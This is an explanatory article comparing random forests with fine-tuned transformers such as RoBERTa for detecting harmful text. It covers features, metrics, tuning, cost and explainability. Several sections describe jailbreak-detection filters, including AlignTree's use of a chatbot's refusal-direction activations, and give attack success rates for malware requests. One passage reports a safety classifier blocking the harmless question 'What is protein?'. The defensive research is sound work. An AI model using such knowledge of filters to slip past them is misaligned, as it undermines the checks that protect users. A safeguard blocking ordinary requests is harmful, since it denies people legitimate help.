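# Random forests and fine-tuned transformers for detecting harmful text: accuracy, cost and explainability

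## Harmful-text classification and the two kinds of classifier

A harmful-text classifier is a program that gives a text a score or label for harm, such as hate speech, abuse or a request for dangerous help. Social media platforms run these programs on users' posts, and chatbot companies run them on what people type and what the chatbot writes back. Classifiers range from small models, such as random forests, that use properties of the text a person can name, to transformers, a kind of neural network for language. The transformer is trained first on a huge body of general text and then on labelled examples of harm. The usual choice of transformer is RoBERTa, which Facebook researchers published in 2019.

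The small model uses the older approach, which *The Text Classification Pipeline* (Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia, 2024) describes in two steps. People decide which properties of a text to measure, and a classifier then learns to predict the label from those measurements. Neural networks displaced this approach during the 2010s, largely because they learn their own representation of a text, so people don't have to choose what to measure.

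### What a decision triggers

Platform software can remove or hide a post that gets a high score, or queue it for a human reviewer. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms in the EU must file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. The database shows about 3.8 billion statements over 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. Unsafe or prohibited products are among the most common grounds, so harmful text accounts for only an unknown share of the total.

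Platforms also take back a lot of decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million of them through the platforms' own channels, and the platforms reversed 30%. (This isn't an error rate for classifiers. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, and human reviewers presumably made some of these.)

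In chatbots, flagged text usually leads to a refusal. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs classifiers that can block a request before the model has written anything or cut an answer off midway, and users can choose to have another model take over. These blocks are distinct from refusals by the model itself, and Anthropic returns the category of the classifier responsible so that developers can tell which one fired. The classifiers also sometimes flag harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?", put to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, triggered a switch to a weaker model.

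Prompts and answers need separate judgements because a harmful prompt can get a harmless answer, such as a refusal. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for chatbots, therefore treats them as two tasks.

### One post through a decision tree

Take an invented post about an invented nationality: "Norlanders are rats and someone should run them out of town."

A feature is a measurable property of a text that a classifier takes as input. Someone building a small model by hand might choose these five:

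| Feature | How the program measures it | Value for this post |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs | counts words that are on a list of slurs | 0 |
| Group named | searches for a nationality, religion or similar from a list | yes |
| Animal comparison | searches for an animal word within five words of the group's name | yes |
| Call to expel or attack | searches for phrases such as "run them out" | yes |
| Quotation marks | counts them | 0 |

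A decision tree is a branching series of tests on such features. In one tree, the first node tests whether the post contains a slur. It doesn't, so the post follows the "no" branch to a second node, which tests for an animal comparison. The post contains one, so it goes to a third node, which tests for a call to expel or attack. The post contains that too, and the "yes" branch ends in a leaf, or end point. If 50 training posts had landed in this leaf and human annotators had labelled 46 of them harmful, the tree's score for the new post would be 46/50, or 0.92.

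A random forest is a collection of such trees, often hundreds. The training software gives each tree a random sample of the texts and features, so the trees differ, and the forest's score is the average of their scores. Three trees with scores of 0.92, 0.64 and 0.84 would give 0.80. If the builder has set the threshold at 0.5, the software flags the post.

If the post instead read "My teacher said Norlanders are rats and someone should run them out of town, so I complained," all five features would have the same values. The post would reach the same leaf and get the same 0.92, though its author is objecting to the abuse. The builder could add a feature for reporting verbs like "said". That would help with this post, but "said" also appears in "As my father always said, Norlanders are rats," whose author endorses the abuse.

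*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system much like this toy. It breaks hate speech into ten yes-or-no questions, including whether the text targets a protected group, whether it contains a slur, and whether the writer endorses the hateful message or merely quotes it. Word lists would do badly on the endorsement question, so a large language model answers all ten, using ten separate calls per text. A single decision tree then classifies the text from the answers. This is an LLM checklist, in which the features keep their readable names but a much larger model produces their values.

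### The same post through a transformer

The transformer starts from the raw text, which software splits into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare word like "Norlanders" might become three pieces, which would bring this post to 14 tokens, including the full stop, plus a marker at each end. Each token then gets an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. In RoBERTa-base, the smaller standard version, the list has 768 entries, and no single entry has a readable meaning.

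Twelve layers then revise these lists. The main operation in each layer is attention, which moves information between tokens. From the current list for each token $j$ the network computes three shorter lists, a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The update for token $i$ is a weighted average of all the values:

$$u_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

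Here $d$ is the length of a query, and the weights $a_{ij}$ for a given token add up to 1. Suppose the weights for "them" are 0.6 on the pieces of "Norlanders" and 0.2 on "rats". Most of the update for "them" then comes from those words, and later layers have something to work with about who is to be run out of town. (Real weights are rarely this tidy. RoBERTa-base also runs twelve such operations side by side in every layer, and then transforms each token's list separately.)

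After the last layer, the classifier uses only the list at the start marker, which by then can carry information from the whole post. In its simplest form, a classification head multiplies each of the list's 768 entries by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns that sum $z$ into a score between 0 and 1, so a sum of 2.2 gives 0.90. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) puts a linear head of this kind on RoBERTa-base. The safety classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) use several transformers, but all end in a head and a sigmoid.

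RoBERTa-base has about 125 million parameters, the numbers that training can adjust. Pretraining gives them their first useful values by teaching the network to predict words hidden in ordinary text, which requires no labels for harm. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples, typically adjusting all the parameters. Dhara and Sheth used 20,000 labelled comments from news sites and went through them once.

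Since any token can affect the list at the start marker, a transformer can give the abusive post and the complaint about it different scores. Whether it does depends on what it learned from its training examples. Dhara and Sheth found harmless comments that their model had flagged seemingly because of a single charged word, much the same mistake as the tree's.

A random forest can also use inputs quite unlike the five in the table. The forest in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, 2025) uses TF-IDF values, which are word counts weighted to give more importance to words that are rare across the collection. The forest in *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter for chatbot prompts, uses embeddings from a neural network. Nobody can make sense of a test on an embedding, such as "entry 212 is above 0.03", so using a random forest doesn't guarantee that a person can follow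 how the classifier works.

### Counting the errors

Dhara and Sheth tested their RoBERTa classifier on 4,000 comments, of which 316 counted as toxic. The results fit in one table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 196 | 120 | 316 |
| Not toxic | 118 | 3,566 | 3,684 |

The standard measures come straight from these counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic: 196/(196 + 118) = 0.624.
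- Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags: 196/316 = 0.620.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags: 118/3,684 = 0.032.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.624 × 0.620/(0.624 + 0.620) = 0.622. It is low whenever either of the two is low.

Accuracy, the share of all comments classified correctly, is (196 + 3,566)/4,000, or 94%. This is much higher than the F1 of 0.62, but a program that never flagged anything would score 92% on the same comments because so few are toxic. Precision also depends heavily on how common harmful text is in the test data, so comparing it across datasets is risky.

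All these numbers apply at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. *Reflex-Guard*, for example, uses a threshold of 0.25, which its developers picked using validation data.

AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Dhara and Sheth's 316 toxic and 3,684 harmless comments form about 1.16 million pairs, and their AUC of 0.937 means that the toxic comment had the higher score in about 1.09 million of them. Calculating this AUC requires the individual scores, which the table doesn't give. With only the flags, and ties counting as half, the AUC would be (1 + 0.620 − 0.032)/2, or 0.79. The rest of the 0.937 comes from the order of scores within each side of the threshold. A classifier can therefore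 rank texts well and still have a mediocre F1.

### The question, and a third option

An interpretable model is one whose computation a person can follow, as with the single tree above. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method after the model has made its prediction, and it can be wrong about what determined the score. For a transformer, the explanation is often a list of words with a number for each one's contribution. A forest of several hundred trees is a borderline case, because a person can read each tree but can't, in practice, follow the average of them all.

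The difference has some legal significance. Under the Digital Services Act, a provider that removes or restricts a user's content must tell the user the grounds for the decision and the facts and circumstances behind it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act. A neural network's score of 0.90 would explain little of this on its own.

On a pool of 48,049 posts and comments, Abusaqer and colleagues got an F1 of 0.926 from RoBERTa and 0.883 from a random forest on TF-IDF features. That four-point gap might rule out the forest for some uses but hardly matter for others, and it could be quite different with better features or text from another source. A useful comparison therefore has to cover when the random forest does as well as the transformer, how much computing, storage and training time it saves, and what can be explained about each model's decisions.

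A third option in 2026 is to prompt a large language model to classify text according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that do this and return their reasoning with the verdict. A developer can change the rule by editing the policy, without the retraining that a classifier trained on labelled examples would need.

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta had begun testing moderation tools built on large language models. By November, employees were telling the Guardian that Meta's AI systems often missed nuance and took down posts they shouldn't have (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Neither the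 employees nor Meta compared the systems with a fine-tuned transformer or a random forest. In October, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, invited public comment on several topics, including how these systems compare with existing classifiers (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

*CoPE* (2025) argues that off-the-shelf language models are too slow and expensive for moderation, and introduces a small one for applying written policies. OpenAI acknowledges that its own models take a lot of time and computing, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate. In domains such as biology and self-harm, the company runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the content they flag to a reasoning model.

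## Building the random forest: which features, which trees

A random forest classifies text using only the numerical features its builder supplies, so the choice of features probably matters more than any setting of the trees. The builder can use five kinds of feature, alone or in combination.

| Features | What they capture | Computing per text | Can a person read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and character n-grams with TF-IDF | the wording | counting | yes, but there may be tens of thousands |
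| Word lists and style measures | whatever the builder thought of in advance | counting | yes |
| A large language model's answers to named questions | meaning, such as who the target is | one or more runs of a large model | the answers yes, the grounds for them no |
| Embeddings | topic and general meaning | one run of a transformer | no |
| Activations from inside a chatbot | how the chatbot's network represents the prompt | very little, if the chatbot is running anyway | barely |

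### Word and character n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring words or characters. "Rats" is a word 1-gram, "run them" is a word 2-gram, and "rat" is a character 3-gram. The program counts the n-grams in a text and weights the counts with TF-IDF. In scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, part of the manual for a widely used Python library, the default weight of a term $t$ in a document $d$ is

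$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \left(\ln\frac{1+n}{1+\text{df}(t)} + 1\right)$$

Here tf is the number of times the term occurs in the document, $n$ is the number of documents in the collection, and df is the number of documents that contain the term. Suppose 9,000 posts out of 10,000 contain "the" and 40 contain "rats". A single occurrence of "the" then has a value of ln(10,001/9,001) + 1 = 1.11, and a single occurrence of "rats" has a value of ln(10,001/41) + 1 = 6.50. The software then scales each post's vector of values to length 1, so that long posts don't get bigger values because of their length.

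The vocabulary comes from the training texts, and the software ignores any word outside it. If no training post mentioned Norlanders, the features for the invented post about them would omit its target. Character n-grams help somewhat, because an unfamiliar or misspelt word still shares pieces with familiar ones. In an example from scikit-learn, "words" and the typo "wprds" count as separate words, but they share four of the eight character 2-grams found in the two.

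Single words also lose their order. "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" give identical counts until the builder adds 2-grams, and 2-grams are numerous. Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024), in *MoJE*, measured the effect on a filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a chatbot past its safety training. Single words gave 30,298 features and an F1 of 0.934. Word pairs gave 271,703 features and 0.872, and both together gave 302,001 and 0.927. Character pairs did nearly as well (0.920) with only 4,966 features. TF-IDF weighting didn't help either, with an F1 of 0.921 on single words against 0.934 for plain counts. (These come from one test split, so a gap of a point or so may well be noise.)

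### Word lists and style measures

The five features in the toy decision tree, such as the count of slurs, are of this kind. Unlike a vocabulary taken from training texts, a list can include words that never appear in those texts, such as "Norlander" in a list of nationalities. But somebody has to think of every entry and keep the list up to date.

Style measures include length, the share of capital letters and reading difficulty. They can behave oddly on short texts. The SMOG index, for example, estimates the years of education a reader needs from the number of words with three or more syllables:

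$$\text{SMOG} = 1.043\sqrt{\text{long words} \times \frac{30}{\text{sentences}}} + 3.13$$

The Norlander post is one sentence with one long word, "Norlanders", so it scores 8.8. If the post named the Dutch instead, it would score 3.1.

*LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (Balek, Sýkora and colleagues, 2025) compared two such measures with a language model's output on 2,000 abstracts of research articles that an expert panel had graded from 1 (best) to 5. The output of a standard grammar checker had almost no correlation with the grade (−0.004), while the language model's yes-or-no answer about grammar errors had a correlation of 0.218. For readability, SMOG had a stronger correlation with the grade (−0.199) than the model's rating did (−0.06). The old formulas are therefore sometimes the better choice, and they cost almost nothing.

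### Answers from a large language model

Balek and colleagues generated features of this kind in two ways. Either people chose the features and wrote a prompt for each, or GPT-4o proposed both the features and the prompts from a description of the dataset and 40 sample rows. A cheaper model then supplied the feature values for every text. When 41 people rated the relevance of 100 proposed features on a five-point scale, 27 features averaged 4 or more and only four averaged 2 or less.

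For the features that people had chosen, the comparison was with SciBERT, a transformer pretrained on scientific text. One task was to predict whether a coronavirus paper had more citations than the median, and the other was to predict the expert grade. The language model's 62 features, nearly all of them yes-or-no, competed with SciBERT's 768-number embeddings:

| Features | Accuracy, citations | Accuracy, expert grade |
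|---|---|---|
| None (naive guess) | 0.502 | 0.180 |
| 62 language-model features | 0.597 | 0.355 |
| TF-IDF | 0.625 | 0.343 |
| SciBERT embeddings | 0.625 | 0.408 |
| TF-IDF plus the 62 features | 0.653 | 0.393 |

In both tasks, the 62 features achieved about 77% of SciBERT's improvement over the naive guess. The test sets had only about 600 and 400 abstracts, so the three-point gap on citations could easily be due to chance. The results with the 62 features and TF-IDF come from boosted trees (explained below), not a forest. The abstracts are also unrelated to harm.

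Balek and colleagues did use a forest on hate speech, with 10,568 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. With TF-IDF features it caught 14% of the hateful sentences. With features that GPT-4o had proposed it caught 54%, and with both sets together 35%. That looks like a big win for the language model, but accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.65. Always guessing the most common label would also have scored 0.87, which means that about 87% of the sentences were harmless. If the other 13% were all hateful, the share $r$ of harmless sentences that the new forest got right follows from

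$$0.65 = 0.87r + 0.13 \times 0.54$$

so $r$ is about 0.67, and the forest wrongly flagged a third of the harmless sentences. The same sum for the TF-IDF forest gives about 2%. A lower threshold might have done much the same for the TF-IDF forest, and results at one threshold can't show which forest ranks the sentences better.

The bill for the Stormfront features was $2.71, or about 26 cents per thousand sentences. That was at half price, because the researchers let OpenAI take up to 24 hours over the job, and few moderation systems can wait that long. On a gaming graphics card of their own, Llama 2 needed 5.9 seconds to answer one question about one abstract. At that speed, the 310,000 prompts behind the 62 features would keep the card busy for three weeks. (Newer models and hardware are presumably quicker.)

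A readable feature name can also hide the fact that the language model is making the decision. On a dataset of food recalls, one of the strongest features GPT-4o proposed was "hazard type", which is nearly the label the forest was supposed to predict. A hate-speech checklist with the question "Is this hateful?" would have the same problem. The forest would mostly repeat the language model's answer, and a person reading the trees would learn little about the reasons for it.

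### Embeddings

A builder can also use a pretrained transformer's embedding of each text as the features. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, a commercial jailbreak filter, is a random forest of this type. According to its model card, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, the forest's only input is a list of 768 numbers, which must come from a matching embedding model that NVIDIA ships with it.

Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, describe the training. They had 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks, and used 80% of them for training. The embedding model stays as it is, so each training prompt needs to go through it only once, and after that the builder can train one forest after another on the stored numbers without a graphics card. In this sense the approach is cheap. (Accuracy is another matter, since F1 ran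 from 0.28 to 0.96 depending on the test set.)

But every new prompt still has to go through the embedding model, which has 137 million parameters according to Snowflake, its developer. That is slightly more than RoBERTa-base. So at prediction time the forest saves no compute over a fine-tuned RoBERTa, unless the system needs the embeddings anyway, perhaps for search.

People can't interpret a forest's tests on embeddings, because the numbers in an embedding don't correspond to named features. Embeddings are therefore a poor choice for someone who picks a random forest to be able to explain its decisions.

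### Activations

Before a chatbot can answer a prompt, its network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, turn these into features for a forest that blocks harmful prompts. They average the activations over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones, and take the difference:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

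They compute this difference at many layers and token positions and keep the one that most influences whether the chatbot refuses, which they call the refusal direction, $r$. If $h$ is the list of activations for the prompt's last token at some layer, the feature for that layer is $h \cdot r / \lVert r \rVert$, which measures how far $h$ points in the refusal direction.

A second group of features comes from support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that here can separate harmful from harmless activations with a curved boundary. Goren and colleagues train eight SVMs per layer and keep the most accurate, half as many as there are layers. A chatbot with 32 layers therefore has 32 projections and 16 SVM scores, or 48 features in all.

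Whether the second group helps depends on the chatbot. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 91% of a set of malware requests succeeded without any defence. A forest trained on the projections alone cut this to 89%, one trained on the SVM scores alone to 33%, and one trained on both to 4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, only 9% succeeded without a defence, and the three forests cut this to 5%, 2% and 5% respectively.

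The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so these features need no extra model. But the builder needs access to the chatbot's internals and has to train a new forest for each chatbot. A person can understand "the activations lean towards refusal" but can't trace it to anything in the prompt.

Goren and colleagues also split the training prompts into five parts and score each part with SVMs trained on the other four. If an SVM scored the prompts it had trained on, its scores would look more reliable than they will be on new prompts, and the forest would give them too much weight. The same precaution applies to any feature that is a trained model's output.

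### Growing one tree

The training software builds a tree from the top down. At each node it looks for the test that best separates harmful from harmless texts, usually by the Gini impurity of the resulting groups:

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of texts in the group with label $k$. With two labels, $G$ is 0 if all the texts have the same label and 0.5 if the group is evenly mixed.

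Suppose a node holds 1,000 posts, of which 200 are harmful. Its impurity is 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. The software could test for an animal comparison, which 100 of the posts contain, 80 of them harmful. That group has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The other 900 posts include 120 harmful ones, for an impurity of 1 − 0.133² − 0.867² = 0.231. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.231 = 0.240, so the test reduces impurity by 0.080. Here it is next to two other candidates:

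| Test | "Yes" group | "No" group | Impurity after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal comparison? | 100 posts, 80 harmful | 900 posts, 120 harmful | 0.240 | 0.080 |
| Slur? | 60 posts, 48 harmful | 940 posts, 152 harmful | 0.274 | 0.046 |
| The word "vermin"? | 5 posts, 5 harmful | 995 posts, 195 harmful | 0.314 | 0.006 |

The software picks the animal comparison and repeats the search in each of the two groups. For a feature with many values, such as a TF-IDF weight, it also tries different cut-off points. It stops splitting a group when every text in the group has the same label or when it reaches a limit the builder has set.

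### From one tree to a forest

A single tree is unstable because changing a few posts in the training data can change its first test, and with it all the tests below. A forest reduces this instability by averaging many different trees. Two sources of randomness, described in scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, make the trees differ.

One is the bootstrap sample. For each tree the software draws as many texts as the training set contains, but with replacement, so it draws some texts repeatedly and others not at all. With 1,000 texts, the chance of missing a given text is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. The missed texts are called out-of-bag, and they provide a free test, since the software can score each text using only the trees that never trained on it. (This test is too optimistic if the data contain near-duplicates or several messages from one conversation, because a text's close relatives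 may have been in the sample.)

At each node, the software also considers only a random subset of the features, by default the square root of their number, such as 2 of 5 hand-built features or 27 of 768 embedding entries. Without this step, a dominant feature would sit at the top of nearly every tree, and the trees would make much the same mistakes.

The benefit of averaging depends on how alike the trees are. If each tree's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two trees is $\rho$, the average of $B$ trees has variance

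$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\sigma^2$$

If a single tree's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the correlation between trees is 0.3, averaging 100 trees reduces the standard deviation to 0.111, and averaging 1,000 reduces it to 0.110. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 reduces it to 0.066 with 100 trees, though each tree may be slightly worse because it has fewer features to choose from.

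### Four features in a clinical-training study

*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared a random forest with six other classifiers on just four features. The data come from 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students interview simulated patients. "Jailbreak" here includes messages that are merely unprofessional or off-task.

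Six annotators had rated 2,302 messages for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction. The researchers fine-tuned seven transformers to predict each rating and kept the best one for each. They then trained the classifiers on the four predicted ratings, with default settings. For the test they held out 11 whole conversations, with 281 messages, of which 61 were jailbreaks. They also ran the test with the annotators' own ratings as features. Five of the seven classifiers did as follows:

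| Classifier | F1, predicted ratings | Errors, predicted ratings | Errors, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.781 | 28 | 20 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.779 | 29 | 17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.770 | 31 | 18 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.761 | 32 | 22 |
| Single decision tree | 0.642 | 49 | 18 |

The forest ranked first on the predicted ratings, but by only one message. In cross-validation on the training conversations, it ranked fifth of the seven by accuracy, with 0.908 against 0.913 for logistic regression and naive Bayes. These results give little reason to prefer a forest for features like these.

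In the last row, averaging many trees cut the errors from 49 to 28 when the features were noisy predictions, but did not reduce them when the features were clean human ratings. This fits the idea that averaging mostly removes noise, although 281 messages is a small test.

The four ratings limited how well the classifiers could perform. Most of the classifiers missed "Listen to his forehead", which makes no medical sense but is normal in tone and topic. They also wrongly flagged "Good for you", presumably because it has no medical content.

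The four ratings are easy to read, but producing them takes four transformers with about 396 million parameters in total, three times as many as RoBERTa-base. Nguyen and colleagues didn't try the obvious alternative of fine-tuning one transformer directly on the jailbreak label, so the study can't show how much accuracy is lost by using the ratings.

### Why n-grams often suit other models better

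N-gram features are sparse, meaning that almost all the values for any one text are zero (typically more than 99%, according to scikit-learn). This makes them difficult for a forest to use. With 30,298 words, the random subset at each node contains 174, so any given word has a 0.6% chance of being included. Most of the words in the subset will be about as rare as "vermin" in the example above, which reduced impurity by just 0.006 even though it occurred only in harmful posts. A path of 20 tests covers at most 20 words, nearly all of them absent from the post.

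Logistic regression, a linear model, gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of all the words in the text, so ten mildly suspicious words can add up to a high score. Boosting, another option, grows trees one after another, usually with every feature available at every node, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

MoJE uses both logistic regression and boosted trees. When trained on all the jailbreak data together, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.995, against 0.982 for logistic regression. Balek and colleagues found that boosted trees did better than forests on the research abstracts, but on their larger datasets the forest did about as well and trained faster. Neither study compares a forest with a linear model on the same n-grams from harmful text, so the argument against forests here is based mostly on how the algorithms work. Training all three kinds of model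 and comparing them would take little compute.

Embeddings avoid this problem because they give every feature a value for every text. Galinkin and Sablotny tried four embedding models, and with three of them a random forest beat both boosted trees and a small neural network in cross-validation.

### Tuning

The number of trees is the easiest setting to choose. More trees rarely reduce accuracy, but past some point they only add computing time, as the variance formula suggests. The default in scikit-learn is 100. Galinkin and Sablotny searched from 32 to 1,024 and also chose 100, while AlignTree uses 50.

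Leaf size and depth control how closely each tree fits its sample. If trees grow until every leaf is pure, each tree's score is 0 or 1, and a single mislabelled post can get its own leaf. Setting a minimum leaf size of 5 or 10, or limiting depth, reduces this overfitting. AlignTree limits depth to 6, so each tree has at most 64 leaves. Balek and colleagues tried minimum leaf sizes of 1, 2 and 5 and maximum depths from 3 to unlimited. The best values depend on the data, so it makes sense to compare them by cross-validation within the training set.

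Class weights matter when harmful texts are rare. A common scheme gives each text the weight $n/(2n_k)$, where $n$ is the number of texts and $n_k$ is the number with the same label. In the 17,085 prompts that Galinkin and Sablotny collected, a jailbreak would get a weight of 17,085/(2 × 1,580) = 5.41 and a harmless prompt would get 0.55. The software uses these weights in the Gini calculation and in the leaf scores. The score of a leaf with 10 jailbreaks and 90 harmless prompts would rise from 0.10 to 54.1/(54.1 + 49.6) = 0.52, so it would no longer estimate how likely a prompt in that leaf is to be a jailbreak.

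The threshold comes last, because the other settings shift the scores. The builder picks it on validation data, according to which errors are worse. Goren and colleagues wanted few false alarms, so they maximised a version of F1 that favours precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{1+\beta^2}{1/P + \beta^2/R}$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and $\beta$ is 0.2. Suppose one threshold gives a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.60, and a lower one gives 0.80 and 0.85. F1 prefers the lower threshold, by 0.82 to 0.74, while $F_{0.2}$ prefers the higher one, by 0.93 to 0.80. For the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B, this method led to a threshold of 0.88, far above the 0.25 in *Reflex-Guard*. Neither number would mean much for another forest, and a builder who changes the features or the class weights has to choose the threshold again.

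## Fine-tuning the transformer so that it is a fair opponent

A random forest can beat a fine-tuned transformer simply because the transformer was fine-tuned badly. Several fine-tuning settings can ruin a run without producing an error message. Giving both models an equal tuning budget helps, but whoever runs the comparison also has to know what a working run looks like.

### From text to loss

After splitting the texts into tokens, the software cuts long ones at a maximum length and pads shorter ones with filler tokens, which attention ignores. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, as does BERT, the 2018 model it improves on. A lower limit saves computing because the number of token pairs that attention compares is the square of the text's length, which is 262,144 for 512 tokens and 16,384 for 128. A low limit may cut almost nothing from social media posts, but the builder should count the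 tokens in the training texts before choosing one.

Next, the builder replaces the pretrained network's output layer with a classification head whose weights start at random values. Training then adjusts the head and the network together to minimise the cross-entropy, averaged over $n$ texts:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_i$ is the classifier's score. A score of 0.90 adds 0.105 to the sum if the text is harmful and 2.303 if it is harmless. The slope of a text's loss with respect to the head's output $z$ is $p_i - y_i$. At a score of 0.90, the slope is −0.10 for a harmful text and 0.90 for a harmless one, so the wrong answer has more influence on the weights. The software propagates these slopes back through all twelve layers and changes every parameter slightly.

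Class weights work as they do in a forest, by multiplying each text's loss. *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) used them on MetaHate, a pool of 1.2 million social media comments of which 20.6% are hateful. The usual formula gives a hateful comment in MetaHate a weight of 2.42 and a harmless one 0.63.

### Choosing the settings

Girón and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base as a rival to their checklist system. Their settings are typical, and those of Chapagain and colleagues are close to them:

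| Setting | Girón and colleagues | Chapagain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 512 tokens | 300 tokens |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 |
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Epochs | up to 5 | 4 |

The batch size is the number of texts used to compute each adjustment of the parameters (a step), and an epoch is one pass through the training data. If the model trained on all 39,568 posts in the largest dataset that Girón and colleagues used, an epoch would take 1,237 steps and five epochs 6,185. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, would rise from zero to its peak over the first 618 steps (the warm-up) and then fall linearly. Weight decay shrinks the parameters a little at each step to limit overfitting.

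Girón and colleagues also used early stopping with a patience of 2, which means that training ends when the validation score has not improved for two epochs in a row. Developers normally keep the version of the model from the best epoch.

The learning rate is probably the first setting to tune. Published values for models of this size mostly lie between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, so three or four trials cover most of the range.

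The number of epochs matters more when there are few labelled texts. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, fine-tuned the large version of BERT on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with 25 random seeds. With three epochs, which is only about 190 steps at their batch size of 16, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they used the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, only one run failed across all three. Someone with 1,000 labelled posts should therefore try far more than three epochs. (This makes failures rarer, but it doesn't replace the missing data. Accuracy was still lower than with the full datasets.)

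The transformer should also get the raw text. Abusaqer and colleagues found that preprocessing the posts lowered BERT's F1 by 1.7 points, presumably because BERT was trained on ordinary text that kept its punctuation and small words. Cleaning the text once for TF-IDF and feeding the result to both models therefore puts the transformer at a disadvantage.

Finally, the builder repeats the run with several random seeds and reports the mean and the spread. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) identifies two sources of randomness, the head's starting weights and the order of the training texts, and the seed determines both. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds across standard language tasks and found none consistently better, although many researchers use the seed 42 out of habit.

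### Smaller and newer options

DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT. *From BERT to Qwen* (Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta, 2025) reports that it has 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, has six layers instead of twelve, and is about 60% faster. It seems to detect hate speech almost as well. On raw posts, Abusaqer and colleagues got an F1 of 0.9252 from DistilBERT and 0.9255 from BERT. In the MetaHate study, DistilBERT scored slightly higher than RoBERTa, 0.894 to 0.891. The MetaHate scores apparently average over both classes. The best model in that study has a reported F1 of 0.898, but its error counts imply an F1 of about 0.77 on hate alone. If the argument for using a random forest is its cost, the forest should be compared with DistilBERT as well as RoBERTa.

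ModernBERT, released in 2024, accepts up to 8,192 tokens. To reduce computation, most of its layers limit attention to nearby tokens. *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark of Slovak language tasks, lists ModernBERT versions with 149 million and 395 million parameters.

Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, pretrained a French ModernBERT on the same text as two older designs to separate the effect of the design from that of the training data. ModernBERT did better than the RoBERTa design and trained faster, but it did worse than DeBERTaV3, another descendant of BERT. Some ModernBERT runs also failed to converge on a question-answering task where the older models did converge, and the results depended heavily on the learning rate.

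There is little sign that ModernBERT detects short hateful posts better than RoBERTa. When the training and test data came from the same source, Girón and colleagues got an AUC of 0.877 from ModernBERT and 0.872 from RoBERTa on one dataset, and 0.859 and 0.873 on another.

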